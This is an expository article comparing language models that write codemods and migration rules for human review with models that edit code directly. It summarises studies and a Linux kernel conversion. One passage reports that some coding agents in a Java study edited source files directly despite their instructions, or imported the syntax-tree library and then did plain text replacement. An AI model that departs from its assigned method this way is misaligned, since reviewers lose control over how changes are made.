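# Language models that write codemods and migration scripts for review instead of editing code directly

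## What a codemod is and what changes when a model writes it

A codemod is a program or rule that automatically changes source code wherever a pattern occurs. Programmers use codemods for changes that are simple but widespread. For example, if a library's developers rename a function, every program that calls it by the old name needs the same correction, perhaps in thousands of places. Making these corrections by hand is slow, and the tedium leads to mistakes.

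A language model can take over such a job in two ways. In direct editing, the model writes the changed code at every place. In the other approach, the model writes a codemod, people and automatic checkers inspect it, and an ordinary program then applies it to the whole codebase without the model. The database equivalent is the SQL migration file, a versioned script of commands that changes a schema or its data. Codemods are much older than language models, and most of what can go wrong with one has little to do with who wrote it, so it makes sense to start with how they work.

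A rule is a codemod written declaratively, as a pattern to match and a replacement. A transform is a codemod written as an ordinary program that takes in code and returns changed code. The engine is the tool that applies a rule or transform, and a site is one place in the code that the change should affect.

### From pattern to changed code

Comby, an engine that handles many programming languages, has about the plainest notation there is. Python's standard library includes a module called `logging`, in which `warn` is an old name for the function `warning`. A Comby rule that brings calls up to date needs two lines:

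```
match:    logging.warn(:[args])
rewrite:  logging.warning(:[args])
```

`:[args]` is a metavariable, a named hole in the pattern that matches any code fragment and can reappear in the replacement. According to Comby's *The Basics*, text outside the holes must match literally, except that spaces and line breaks can differ somewhat.

Suppose a file contains the line `logging.warn("disk %s is full", name)`. The engine first parses the file, working out its structure from its characters. Most engines represent the program as a syntax tree, in which a function call, for example, is a node with its arguments as branches. Comby, which van Tonder and Le Goues (2019) introduced in *Lightweight Multi-Language Syntax Transformation with Parser Parser Combinators*, tracks only where brackets open and close and which stretches of text are strings or comments. It treats the rest as plain characters.

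Next, in the matching step, Comby scans the file from left to right, trying the pattern at each point until `logging.warn(` fits. It then binds the metavariable `args` to everything up to the parenthesis that closes the call, which here is `"disk %s is full", name`. To rewrite the call, the engine copies that value into the replacement. Finally, it prints the result, which for Comby means replacing the matched text and leaving the rest of the file unchanged. The line now reads `logging.warning("disk %s is full", name)`.

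A transform that works on a syntax tree has to print the tree back as text, which often isn't trivial. Python's built-in tree doesn't store comments or layout, so a naive transform removes both from the file. Comby can also lose a comment that sits inside the matched code if no hole captures it.

Developers usually begin with a dry run, in which the engine shows diffs (the lines it would remove and add) without saving anything. If the diffs look right, the developer runs the codemod again to save the changes and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the code's owners review and merge.

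### Text, syntax and types

For this particular rename, a one-line text replacement with `sed`, the old Unix find-and-replace tool, would do the same job as Comby, because the arguments pass through untouched. The difference shows once a change depends on knowing where something ends. An example on OCaml's *comby* package page asks for a regular expression that captures the whole condition in this line of C:

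```c
if (scanf("%d) %d", &x, &y) == 2)
```

When an `if` condition contains a string with a closing parenthesis in it, a pattern that stops at the first closing parenthesis ends inside the string. A pattern that continues to the last one on the line matches too much if another follows the condition. The Comby pattern `if (:[condition])` finds the correct end because Comby's engine ignores parentheses inside strings.

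Two other engines, ast-grep and GritQL, match against a full syntax tree, and each of their metavariables must match a complete node. *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (Allain, Blot and colleagues, 2026) points out that Comby cannot tell a variable from a function call when the two look alike as text. Syntax-tree engines can make that distinction, and ast-grep rules can also restrict where a match occurs, such as inside a certain kind of node. However, the file has to parse. When van Tonder and Le Goues ran the C++ checker `clang-tidy` on the source of PHP, it failed on compiler-specific extensions in the header files, whereas Comby processed the code without trouble.

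A syntax tree still doesn't show what a name refers to. This caused errors when Van Tonder and Le Goues applied a rule for the language Go. Go programmers sometimes check that a list is not `nil` (empty of any value) before looping over it. The check is redundant, because looping over a `nil` list does nothing, so the rule deletes it. Van Tonder and Le Goues sent changes made with this rule and others to 50 open-source projects, and only two changes were outright wrong. Both deleted `nil` checks in Go's own repository where the variable was a pointer, for which the check matters. The code looks identical either way. A type-aware transform would look up the variable's type before changing the code, and the two researchers suggest getting the type from a language server, the background program that supplies code editors with such information. For a similar problem in the language Dart, they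 matched only variables whose names end in "s", guessing that a plural name probably holds a list. This worked on every change they checked, but it isn't a method to rely on.

### Where the logging rule goes wrong

The same blindness affects the logging rule. Here it is at work on two files, with comments showing what it does to each call:

```python
# server.py
import logging
from logging import warn
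log = logging.getLogger(__name__)

logging.warn("disk %s is full", name)   # changed, correctly
warn("disk is full")                    # missed
log.warn("disk is full")                # missed

# forestry.py
logging = HarvestMonitor()              # has its own warn method
logging.warn(crew)                      # changed, wrongly
```

The two missed calls are under-matches, sites that the rule fails to find. One reaches the function through a direct import and the other through a logger held in another variable, so neither contains the text `logging.warn(`. The forestry call is an over-match, a change the rule should not have made. Its `logging` object concerns felled trees and has no method called `warning`, so the program will fail when it reaches that line.

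The usual measures of these errors are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the changes made that are right, here one of two. Recall is the share of sites found, here one of three. Some studies define the terms differently. Reviewers are much more likely to notice a wrong change than a missed site, because a missed site doesn't appear in the diff and finding it takes a separate search for whatever the rule left behind.

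Loosening the pattern to `:[[obj]].warn(:[args])`, where the doubled brackets match any single word before the dot, would catch `log.warn`. It would also catch `warnings.warn`, which belongs to a different Python module and has no counterpart named `warning`, so the looser rule would break working code in many projects. Even the strict version can match too much, because Comby compares ordinary text character by character and will also find `logging.warn(` inside `audit_logging.warn(entry)`.

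Somebody has to decide how broadly a rule should apply, and an example of the desired change often doesn't settle it. Nobody could tell from the first call and its corrected form alone whether `log.warn` should change too. Allain and colleagues found that when language models inferred rules from example edits, some rules were too broad and others too narrow.

### Codemods before language models

Linux developers have had a tool for this since 2008, when Coccinelle, an engine for C code, was first released. Its rules look like patches, with a minus sign on lines to delete, a plus sign on lines to add, and metavariables for whatever varies from site to site. Lawall and Muller (2018) report in *Coccinelle* that it had led to over 6,000 kernel commits by 2018. Comby followed in 2019 and works across languages, but is somewhat less precise. Other researchers tried to infer rules from examples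 so that people wouldn't have to write them. The standard method was anti-unification, which lines up several code fragments, keeps what they share and puts a hole wherever they differ. From `logging.warn("disk full")` and `logging.warn("no route", host)` it would produce something like `logging.warn(:[args])`. Allain and colleagues trace a series of such tools, including PyEvolve, which coped better with variations in data and control flow, and MELT, which mined pull requests for rules. These tools could learn deletions and modifications but not pure additions, which have no old code to match. Without further constraints, anti-unification also tends to produce rules so general that they match almost anything.

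### Two workflows for a model

A language model can also write rules from examples or from a plain description of the change. The main difference from direct editing is that the model writes the rules for changing the code instead of making the changes itself.

| | Direct editing | Write, review, run |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes | the new code at every site | one rule or transform |
| Reviewers read | the diff at every site | the codemod, plus as many dry-run diffs as they choose |
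| The change itself comes from | the model | the engine |
| Randomness enters | afresh at every site | once, while the model writes the codemod |
| A mistake | may differ from site to site | recurs wherever the pattern matches |

A language model produces text by sampling, so the same request can yield different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but Allain and colleagues, who set it to zero throughout their study, note that even this does not guarantee identical output. A model editing code directly might therefore handle the first 400 sites one way and the 401st another. A model is just as unpredictable while writing a codemod, and it may go through several drafts as test results come back. But once a reviewer has approved the codemod, it runs without the model, so sampling no longer affects the edits.

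From there the process is deterministic, so the same codemod and engine version, run on the same code, always produce the same result. That makes a dry run a reliable preview. It also means a team can approve a codemod on Monday, let colleagues keep editing the code all week, and generate the actual change on Friday from the code as it is then.

A codemod is idempotent if running it a second time changes nothing. The logging rule is idempotent because its output, `logging.warning(`, doesn't contain `logging.warn(`. The first example in Comby's guide turns `fmt.Println(:[arguments])`, Go's command for printing a line, into `fmt.Println(fmt.Sprintf("comby says %s", :[arguments]))`. That rule isn't idempotent because its output still matches the pattern, so each further run adds another `fmt.Sprintf` call around the arguments. This matters because people run codemods repeatedly, to catch new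 code or to reach matches nested inside other matches, which Comby skips by default on a first pass.

Neither property makes a codemod correct. A deterministic rule can be wrong, and it will then repeat the same error everywhere it applies. But because the error has a single cause, correcting the rule and running it again removes the error everywhere, whereas the scattered mistakes a model makes when it edits code directly have to be found one by one.

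### One short text or many diffs

The argument for having models write codemods is that reviewing one short script is easier and safer than reviewing many diffs. Cummins, Seeker and colleagues at Meta made this argument in *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms* (2024). They describe transforms written by a model as "easy to inspect, debug, and validate", and argue that direct rewriting requires somebody to check every output. In their experiment, the transforms averaged 34 lines and were more precise than direct rewriting.

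A recent change to the Linux kernel, too large for anyone to read comfortably in full, shows both the appeal and the limits of the idea. Kernel code used to request memory by giving a size in bytes. Kees Cook, a kernel developer, introduced functions that take the type of the object instead, which lets the compiler catch mismatches. Cook's pull request *kmalloc_obj branch for v7.0-rc1* (2026) presented a 124-line Coccinelle script that would convert almost 20,000 calls across 8,007 files. The diff was so large that Cook, writing to the kernel mailing list in February 2026, said he had never emailed it and had only placed snapshots where an automatic build service could test them.

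The script was hundreds of times shorter than the change it produced, but it was not proportionally simpler. Much of it excluded plain integer types, because many of those allocations needed a person to examine them one at a time. Cook had spent four kernel releases fixing type mismatches that the conversion would expose, and he added another exclusion the day he submitted the script, after finding a case over the weekend that needed it. A reader could have checked from the 124 lines that each exclusion worked as intended, but would have needed knowledge of the kernel's code, or a trial run, to notice a missing one.

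A problem appeared after the merge that reviewing the script's patterns would not have caught, because a rule can match every site correctly and still connect them all to one faulty definition. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, traced what looked like the underlying bug to a stray exclamation mark in a helper definition behind the new functions. Torvalds (2026) wrote on the mailing list that the check was backwards and reported an overflow exactly when there was none.

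While reading the diffs, Torvalds (2026) noticed that nearly every converted call passed the same option, `GFP_KERNEL`. He confirmed this with a quick text search and proposed making that option the default so that most calls could omit it. He then made most of this second change himself, largely with `sed` scripts, after his attempt to use Coccinelle for some of it crashed partway. He checked the results by eye and by script, and built and booted the kernel. Earlier that day he had been ready to revert the whole conversion. That night, Torvalds (2026) wrote that he had enjoyed the first few hundred cases, but that with about 15,000 of them it "gets very old very quickly".

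## Meta's experiment: writing the transform against rewriting each program

In October 2024, Cummins and colleagues published what seems to be the first direct comparison of the two workflows. They had a model make the same changes to short Python programs both by rewriting each program and by writing a transform. Other researchers had already used language models to help produce rules. *Unprecedented Code Change Automation* (2024) introduced PyCraft, a tool that had a model write many variations of an example change and then inferred rules from them. But its developers compared it with older rule-inference tools, not with a model that edits code directly.

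Cummins and colleagues presented their work at a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning for systems. Their main model was Llama 3.1 405B, which newer models have since overtaken, so the scores are out of date. The experiment's design still matters because later studies have tested only parts of the same comparison.

### How the model wrote a transform

Each transform was a Python function that takes a program's syntax tree and returns a changed one. Written this way, the logging rename would look something like this:

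```python
import ast

class RenameWarn(ast.NodeTransformer):
    def visit_Call(self, node):
        self.generic_visit(node)
        f = node.func
        if (isinstance(f, ast.Attribute) and f.attr == "warn"
                and isinstance(f.value, ast.Name) and f.value.id == "logging"):
            f.attr = "warning"
        return node
```

The Comby version is two lines long and looks like the code it changes. This version is nine lines long, and a reader has to know that Python runs `visit_Call` on every function call in the program. But it compares whole names, so it leaves `audit_logging.warn(entry)` unchanged, whereas the Comby rule changed it.

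The model didn't write such a function in one go. It worked through a loop:

1. The model receives three examples of the change, each a program before and after.
2. It describes the change in words.
3. It revises that description up to 10 times.
4. It writes a transform that implements the description.
5. A sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm, runs the transform on 10 examples and compares the results with the correct outputs.
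6. If any result is wrong, the model analyses the failure.
7. It writes a new version of the transform and tries again, for up to 50 attempts.

Much of the method's strength probably comes from the sandbox, where a transform can be tested on programs with known answers before it is applied to any others. A direct edit to a new program has no known answer to compare with, so the best available check is usually running the program's own tests, if it has any.

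The loop can only catch mistakes that its examples expose, though. If all ten contain `logging.warn` and none contains `log.warn`, a transform that misses `log.warn` will pass on the first attempt.

### The results

The experiment covered 16 kinds of change, with 30 pairs of programs for each, or 480 in all. The programs averaged 11 lines. For each kind of change, the loop could use 10 of the pairs, another 10 stayed hidden for the final test, and the last 10 contained programs that the change should leave alone. Cummins and colleagues repeated the experiment 10 times.

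On average, one in 20 of the transforms' changes was wrong (a precision of 0.95), compared with two in five when the model rewrote the code directly (0.60). Recall was almost the same, at 0.99 for the transforms and 1.00 for direct rewriting. Cummins and colleagues count seven transforms as perfectly precise in their abstract, but eight have a precision of 1.00 in their detailed results, possibly because of rounding.

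One of the weaker transforms dealt with list comprehensions that have a condition, such as `[x for x in xs if x > 0]`, which build a list in compact Python syntax. It had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. People can write this sort of code in many equivalent ways, which makes it hard for a transform to recognize every version.

Smaller models needed more attempts, but their final transforms were about as good. That makes sense if the sandbox rejects bad drafts from any model. It would also mean a team could use a cheap model and accept more failed attempts, at least for changes this small.

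### Problems with the measures

The recall figures are less informative than they seem, because a program that needed changing lowered recall only if it came out unchanged. A model that edited every program incorrectly would still have scored 1.00. This inflates recall for direct rewriting, since a model asked to rewrite a program will nearly always change something.

Precision, by contrast, counted a changed program as right only if it matched the expected output exactly. If the model rewrote a loop correctly but gave a new variable a different name, that counted as an error. This affects transforms less, because the correction loop keeps revising them until they reproduce the expected style. Some of the precision gap between 0.95 and 0.60 may therefore reflect harmless differences.

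A precision of 0.60 could also arise in very different ways. For example, if ten hidden programs need a particular change and ten don't, a model that alters all of the first ten might get six right and four wrong and leave the other ten untouched. Or it might get all ten right and needlessly alter six or seven of the others. A developer could largely avoid needless edits by searching for likely sites first and showing the model only those files, but incorrect edits to programs that do need the change would be much harder to fix.

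Finally, the comparison favored the transforms, which had up to 50 attempts with feedback, while direct rewriting had no retry loop. Part of that advantage is fair, because a transform has to be right only once, which justifies the extra attempts. But coding agents now routinely run programs, read the errors and correct their own edits, and the experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain if direct rewriting did the same.

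### The cost of reading a transform

The transforms averaged 34.4 lines, about the length of three test programs combined. By line count, reading a transform is less work than reading the rewritten code when there are four or more programs to check.

Reviewers usually read diffs, however, and a small change to an 11-line program might show only two lines removed and two added. A 34-line transform is as long as eight or nine of these four-line diffs. Somebody also has to supply the ten examples that the loop tests against and check that they are right. Ten pairs of 11-line programs come to about 220 lines. A reviewer who reads those as well as the transform reads about 254 lines, so the transform saves reading only if it replaces more than about 64 diffs.

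This matters little for a change like the kernel's, with almost 20,000 sites, but it might be decisive for a change at 30 sites. Comparing line counts also assumes that all lines are equally hard to read, and the logging example suggests they aren't. Cummins and colleagues did not measure how long reviewers took or how many mistakes reviewers caught, so the experiment supports their claim about precision but not their claim that transforms are easy to inspect.

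### Direct editing with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with a 2025 or 2026 model for both methods, so it is unknown whether the gap of 0.35 has held. Studies of model-written rules have mostly made other comparisons. Allain and colleagues tested three models with three rule languages, and *SPELL* (Ramos, Gamboa and colleagues, 2026) used the older rule miner MELT as its baseline. The available evidence suggests that newer models still change more than they should when they edit directly, but have become much better at producing working code.

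Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a repeat of Meta's comparison in *When Modernization Breaks Working Code*. They asked five models to update 100 PHP files from a 2014 version of WordPress without changing what the code does, and gave the same files to Rector, a tool that applies rules written by people. They then ran 630 hidden checks on the results.

| | Files passing every check | Working files broken | Faulty files repaired |
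|---|---|---|---|
| Original files, unchanged | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Rector | 82 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59 | 32 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 58 | 33 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 40 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 51 | 1 |

Most of the damage was unnecessary. The code in 73 of the files already passed every check and needed no changes for the new version of PHP. The models broke between 26 and 44 of these files, and Rector broke six. Many of the broken files failed to load at all. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the special method `__set()` a return type that PHP doesn't allow for it, and all nine of the file's checks failed.

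This result favors rules, but it is limited evidence for the question here because people wrote Rector's rules. The models were also all from 2025 or earlier, had one try, saw one file at a time and couldn't run anything. A simple syntax check would have helped. When Mahmud and colleagues restored the original file wherever PHP's own checker rejected the new one, each model recovered between 8 and 15 files. The best model still reached only 69, well short of the 83 that passed with no changes.

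Newer models make unneeded changes too. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible fix for each. The functions averaged 10.4 lines, about as short as Meta's programs. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to fix a bug that needed only one line corrected. The model's version passed the same tests as the one-line fix.

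Models differ a lot in how much code they change unnecessarily. GPT-5.5, on a high reasoning setting, unnecessarily changed more than four times as much code as Claude Opus 4.7. When the researchers asked models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average unnecessary change fell from about 20% of the function's length to 13%, and slightly more of the fixes worked.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 100 repairs that passed the tests but changed far more than the smallest fix. Of those they could judge, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternatives. An exact-match rule like Meta's would reject all of them, which would be right in most cases but wrong in a little more than one in six. This figure can't simply be applied to Meta's 0.60, because the repairs were bug fixes and the researchers selected the largest edits.

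### Finding every site

Direct rewriting had perfect recall in Meta's experiment, where the model received every program that needed changing, one at a time. Recall is lower in real codebases, where a model first has to find the places to change and misses many of them.

*What a diff makes* (2025) tested AIMigrate, a tool that has a model update code directly. Moving a typhoid simulation to a new version of the library it was built on required 220 changes. The tool made 104 of them (47%) correctly in its first run, and combining the results of four runs raised that to 131.

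Later models have not solved the problem. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gave coding agents refactoring tasks, which reorganize code without changing what it does, and even the best model missed call sites in a meaningful share of them. Scores generally fell as the changes got larger, but rose slightly above 571 lines, where many of the tasks were mass renames, a mechanical change that suits a codemod. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) reports an audit of failures on another set of refactoring tasks. In 50.9% of the failures, the model had made the local change correctly but had not updated the code that depended on it.

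Fixed rules can also fail at this scale, sometimes more often than agents do. *FreshBrew* (2025) tested a ready-made upgrade recipe on 228 Java projects, using OpenRewrite, an engine that works on a detailed syntax tree. OpenRewrite couldn't build the tree for 69 of the projects, and AI agents did better overall. The paper notes that OpenRewrite is meant to save developers time, not to complete upgrades on its own. A general recipe also can't anticipate each project's peculiarities, whereas a model can write a transform for a specific case.

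### Newer models as authors of transforms

Few studies have measured how well 2026 models do that. The most thorough is Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus's *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026). They collected 157 cases in which a Java project stopped compiling because a library it used had changed. Agents running four different models then wrote transforms to repair the projects, using the compiler's error messages as feedback.

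In the best set-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 66 of the 157 projects, or 42%, with all their tests passing. Reyes and colleagues report a higher fix rate, 78.6%, because they leave out cases where the agent produced no usable transform. The other models did much worse. DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote 148 transforms that compiled, but only 29 of them repaired the project. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, wrote 85 that compiled, of which two repaired the project. Meta's finding that smaller models write equally good transforms evidently doesn't extend to harder changes like these.

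The study had no direct-editing arm. Reyes and colleagues mention earlier work in which models patched projects directly and repaired up to 27% of cases from the same benchmark. *DepRepair* (2026) reports that, by direct editing, GPT-5.5 fixed 82.1% of 95 projects with similar problems and Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 71.6%. The models and cases differ too much for these results to show which approach is more reliable, but the *DepRepair* results make it hard to argue that direct editing is generally the less reliable way to repair a single project.

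A transform should have the advantage when the same change has to happen in many places. Reyes and colleagues tested this by running 16 of the working transforms on 129 other projects that the same library updates had broken. The transforms fixed 43 of the projects, or a third. In 72 of the 86 failures, the transform ran without error but found nothing to change, because the project used the library in a way that the original project hadn't. In the other 14, the transform matched too much. One transform correctly moved a group of labels to a library's new name, but also moved `@Nullable`, which doesn't exist there.

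Each of these transforms was based on the errors in a single project, so the agent had little reason to handle other cases. When all the projects used the library the same way, at least 80% of the repairs carried over to other projects. Reyes and colleagues suggest showing the agent several projects at once, which would bring their method closer to Meta's use of ten examples.

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *RuleFlow*, come closest to having one model both rewrite programs directly and write transforms. They used GPT-4.1 to speed up programs written with pandas, a Python library for data analysis. When the model rewrote individual snippets, 64% of its 4,138 attempts were correct, and only 5.7% were both correct and faster. The researchers kept the best rewrites and had the model turn them into general rules that an ordinary program could apply to new code. At least one rule applied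 in 88 of 102 new programs.

This task differs from Meta's, and the rules had an advantage because they were derived from rewrites that had already passed automatic tests. Even so, when Singh and colleagues inspected the 120 rules by hand, they found errors and discarded 32. Some of the faulty rules assumed that a dataset had no missing values, though real datasets often have them.

Models don't always write a transform, even when that would be the better method. Some of the agents in the Java study edited the source files directly despite their instructions. Others imported the syntax-tree library but then did a plain text replacement. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code rarely writes scripts to edit code, and *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) traces this to its built-in instructions, which tell the model to prefer editing existing files to creating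 new ones. That can be expensive. In a small test described in *I Benchmarked 5 File Editing Strategies for AI Coding Agents*, the developer Ceyhun Aksan found that making ten changes to a 1,053-line file one by one used about 25,000 tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for), while having the agent write a script of `sed` commands used about 7,000.

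## Comby, ast-grep and GritQL rules inferred from real code changes

The transforms in Meta's experiment were Python programs, and language models have seen a great deal of Python. Rules for engines like Comby, ast-grep and GritQL are shorter and look more like the code they change, but each engine has its own small language that models have seen little of. Allain and colleagues tested whether models can write these rules. They showed each model a real code change by a programmer and asked for rules that would reproduce it. They presented the results at the ASE software engineering conference in Munich in October 2026.

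### The same rule in three languages

One of the study's examples corrects a common mistake in machine learning. In the Python library scikit-learn, `fit_transform` works out a scale from some data and then applies it, whereas `transform` applies a scale worked out earlier. Test data should go through `transform`, so that it ends up on the same scale as the training data. The study gives this Comby rule for the correction:

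```
match="scaled_x_test=:[obj].fit_transform(:[arg])"
rewrite="scaled_x_test=:[obj].transform(:[arg])"
```

A direct translation into ast-grep looks like this:

```yaml
id: scale-test-data
language: python
rule:
  pattern: scaled_x_test = $OBJ.fit_transform($ARG)
fix: scaled_x_test = $OBJ.transform($ARG)
```

And this is the GritQL version:

```
language python
`scaled_x_test = $obj.fit_transform($arg)` => `scaled_x_test = $obj.transform($arg)`
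```

The three rules match different code, though they look almost the same. Comby ignores differences in spacing only where the pattern has a space. The Comby rule has none around the equals sign, so it matches `scaled_x_test=scaler.fit_transform(x)` but misses the more usual `scaled_x_test = scaler.fit_transform(x)`. ast-grep and GritQL compare syntax trees, which don't include this spacing.

Comby's `:[arg]` metavariable matches any number of arguments, whereas ast-grep's `$ARG` matches exactly one node, so the ast-grep rule skips a call with two arguments. The rule must use `$$$ARGS` to match any number, as documented in ast-grep's *Pattern Syntax*.

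An ast-grep pattern also has to be code that parses on its own. ast-grep's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of `"key": "$VAL"`, a single entry in a JSON file, which fails as a pattern because it is only part of an object. The rule writer has to supply a whole object and then specify which part to match. Comby is less strict, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists `if len(:[X]) == 0`, the beginning of a Go statement without its body, as a pattern that works. But Comby ignores indentation, which Python uses to mark where a block ends, so rules that move or delete whole blocks of Python are awkward to write.

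GritQL makes it easy to attach conditions to a rule. Another rule in the study removes the second argument from a call to `predict` only if that argument is `None`. Documentation from Grit, GritQL's developer, includes a condition that keeps a rule from changing logging calls inside tests.

Like the logging rule, these three don't check what a name refers to, so `scaler` may not be a scikit-learn object. ast-grep's *Comparison With Other Frameworks* lists this as one of the tool's weaknesses.

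### One diff in, rules out

The study used 2,207 human-written changes to Python or Java code from six existing datasets. They ranged in difficulty from single-statement bug fixes to library replacements, which usually required changing several statements at once.

For each change, the model received the diff and eight sample rules in the target language, and wrote one or more rules. The engine ran these rules on the original code, and the researchers compared the result with the programmer's version. They tested Comby once with a fixed set of samples and once with samples chosen by a search for the most relevant of more than 1,700 existing rules. With ast-grep and GritQL, that made four set-ups for each of the six datasets, or 24 combinations.

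The three models were GPT-5.4, the open-weight GPT-oss-120B, and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a laptop. Each model had one attempt per change and saw no error messages. To keep the comparison between languages fair, Allain and colleagues restricted the models to basic matching and replacing, which removed most of the conditions that rule writers normally use to narrow a rule.

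The engine ran each rule on the same code the model had just seen in the diff, whereas transforms in Meta's experiment had to work on programs the model had never seen. A rule in this study could therefore get full marks by copying the old lines into the pattern and the new lines into the replacement, with no metavariables. Such literal rules would have been a useful baseline, but the study doesn't include them.

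### Anti-unification

The baseline it does include is anti-unification, which in its usual form finds the most specific pattern that fits two expressions. Cerna and Kutsia (2023), in *Anti-unification and Generalization*, trace the idea to work by Plotkin and Reynolds in 1970 and illustrate it with two expressions like these:

```
f(a, g(a, b))
f(c, g(c, d))
```

The algorithm compares them from the outside in. Both apply `f` to two arguments, so it keeps `f`. The first arguments, `a` and `c`, differ, so it replaces them with a variable, `x`. Both second arguments apply `g`, so it keeps `g`. Inside `g`, `a` and `c` are paired again, so it reuses `x`, but `b` and `d` are a new pair, so it replaces them with a new variable, `y`. The result is `f(x, g(x, y))`.

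Substituting `a` and `b` for `x` and `y` gives the first expression, and substituting `c` and `d` gives the second. The patterns `f(x, y)` and `x` would also fit both, but they omit structure that the two expressions share. Logicians call `f(x, g(x, y))` the least general generalization.

*Learning Quick Fixes from Code Repositories* (Rolim, Soares et al., 2018) applies this to edits in Java projects. From `args[i].equals("--launchdiag")` and `args[i].equals("--noclasspath")`, the tool infers the pattern `args[i].equals(?1)`, where `?1` is a hole. More varied examples make the rule more general. For instance, adding an edit to `x.equals("abc")` widens the pattern to `?1.equals(?2)`. The tool does the same for the code after the edits, and it produces a rule only if every hole in the new code corresponds to one in the old code.

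With a single diff, there is no second example to compare, so the study's baseline compares the code before and after the change and puts a metavariable wherever the two match. For the rename from `logging.warn("disk full")` to `logging.warning("disk full")`, that would give something like `:[a].warn(:[b])`, which no longer includes `logging`. *MELT* (Ramos, Manquinho and colleagues, 2023) avoids part of this problem by never replacing the names of classes, methods or keyword arguments.

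The baseline's rules nearly always ran in Comby and GritQL, but they seldom made the correct change. Metavariables made up as much as 62% of their patterns on average, compared with at most 22% for any model, so many of the patterns were far too general. On Defects4J, a collection of Java bug fixes, the baseline never reproduced more than 2.4% of the programmers' changes. Its best result overall was 36.4%, but that was four successes among the 11 rules that ran, on a dataset of 45 changes.

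### Rules that don't run

GPT-5.4's rules ran for 68.2% to 100% of the changes, depending on the dataset and language. GritQL rules ran most reliably, at 99.4% or more on every dataset. For ast-grep, the share was 73.3% to 93.0%. For Comby, it depended on the samples in the prompt. On BugsInPy, a collection of Python bug fixes, 68.2% of the Comby rules ran with the fixed samples and 93.9% with the retrieved ones.

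Allain and colleagues examined 60 failures from the three models and found that most were formatting errors. The models added explanations, such as a `//` comment saying what the rule replaces, to files where that isn't valid syntax. They often left out the separators between consecutive ast-grep rules. They also tried to match two unrelated pieces of code with one pattern, which neither ast-grep nor GritQL allows. The stray explanations may matter less in GritQL, because Grit designed the language to ignore anything after `//`.

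These are the least worrying failures in the study because the engine rejects the rule at once, so nobody will approve it by accident. A model that saw the error message could probably fix the rule, and retrying would take few tokens, since GPT-5.4 needed an average of only 108 to 471 per change. The correction loop in Meta's experiment would have caught mistakes like these on the first run.

### Rules that make the wrong change

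A rule can run and still produce code that differs from the programmer's. The table shows how often the output of GPT-5.4's rules had exactly the same syntax tree as the programmer's version, as a percentage of the cases in which the rules ran.

| Dataset | Changes | Comby, fixed samples | Comby, retrieved samples | ast-grep | GritQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused library functions (Python) | 43 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 67.5 | 46.5 |
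| ManySStuBs4J: one-statement bug fixes (Java) | 528 | 56.4 | 57.6 | 62.5 | 56.4 |
| Defects4J: larger bug fixes (Java) | 427 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 49.4 | 35.4 |
| BugsInPy: larger bug fixes (Python) | 559 | 28.9 | 11.8 | 54.1 | 33.5 |
| PyMigBench: moves to another library (Python) | 605 | 49.9 | 45.7 | 57.6 | 40.1 |
| JMigBench: Java 8 to Java 11 | 45 | 45.5 | 60.0 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

The paper's text also mentions 56.0% for Defects4J, but the highest figure in its detailed results is 49.4%.

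These percentages leave out rules that didn't run, so they overstate the results for ast-grep, where that happened often. Its 67.5% in the first row represents 27 of the 40 changes for which the rules ran, but there were 43 changes in total. If the failures count as misses, GPT-5.4 reproduced about 46% of all the changes with ast-grep, 41% with GritQL and 35% to 36% with Comby. ast-grep still has the highest rate, even though it rejected more rules than GritQL did.

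One possible reason is that ast-grep's strictness leads a model to break a change into small pieces. For the library moves in PyMigBench, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 5.4 ast-grep rules of about 70 characters each. In Comby, with retrieved samples, it wrote three rules of about 242 characters each, roughly twice as much text in total. Allain and colleagues also recommend splitting complex changes into smaller rules, because the results are more reliable and easier to understand.

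The effect of the retrieved samples is less clear. The researchers conclude that the samples hurt performance, probably because most came from Python code and were of little use for other changes. GPT-5.4's results don't fit that explanation well, since its biggest drop was on BugsInPy, which is Python, and one of its biggest gains was on JMigBench, which is Java.

GPT-5.4 was the best of the three models. It did significantly better than GPT-oss-120B in 12 of the 24 combinations and significantly worse in two. It also got 347 changes right that neither of the others did, compared with 81 for GPT-oss-120B and five for Llama. The changes that all three got right were mostly one-liners.

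The smaller models' typical mistake was to make only part of a change. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a pattern for the exact fragment that differed, when it needed one that covered a complete piece of the syntax tree. Llama repeated itself, writing an average of 29 rules for each one-statement bug fix in Comby with fixed samples.

As in Meta's experiment, a rule that solved the problem differently from the programmer counted as wrong. Defects4J and BugsInPy include tests that show whether a bug is gone, so Allain and colleagues ran them on the outputs that didn't match the programmer's version, and found that most still had the bug. The highest success rate was 17.9%, where 38 of 212 outputs from GPT-5.4's ast-grep rules repaired the bug. Across both datasets and all the languages, 78 of the 1,826 GPT-5.4 outputs tested passed, or about 4%.

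The rules score much higher on another measure in the study, the similarity between the two syntax trees. This measure isn't very informative, because a small bug fix leaves nearly all of the tree unchanged. On the one-statement fixes in Comby, the anti-unification baseline scored 96.3% for similarity but got only 3.9% of the fixes right.

### Specific and general rules

A rule that reproduces one change is useful as a codemod only if it also works elsewhere. Allain and colleagues measured this by running the rules that had produced a correct result on all the changes in the same dataset and counting how often they matched.

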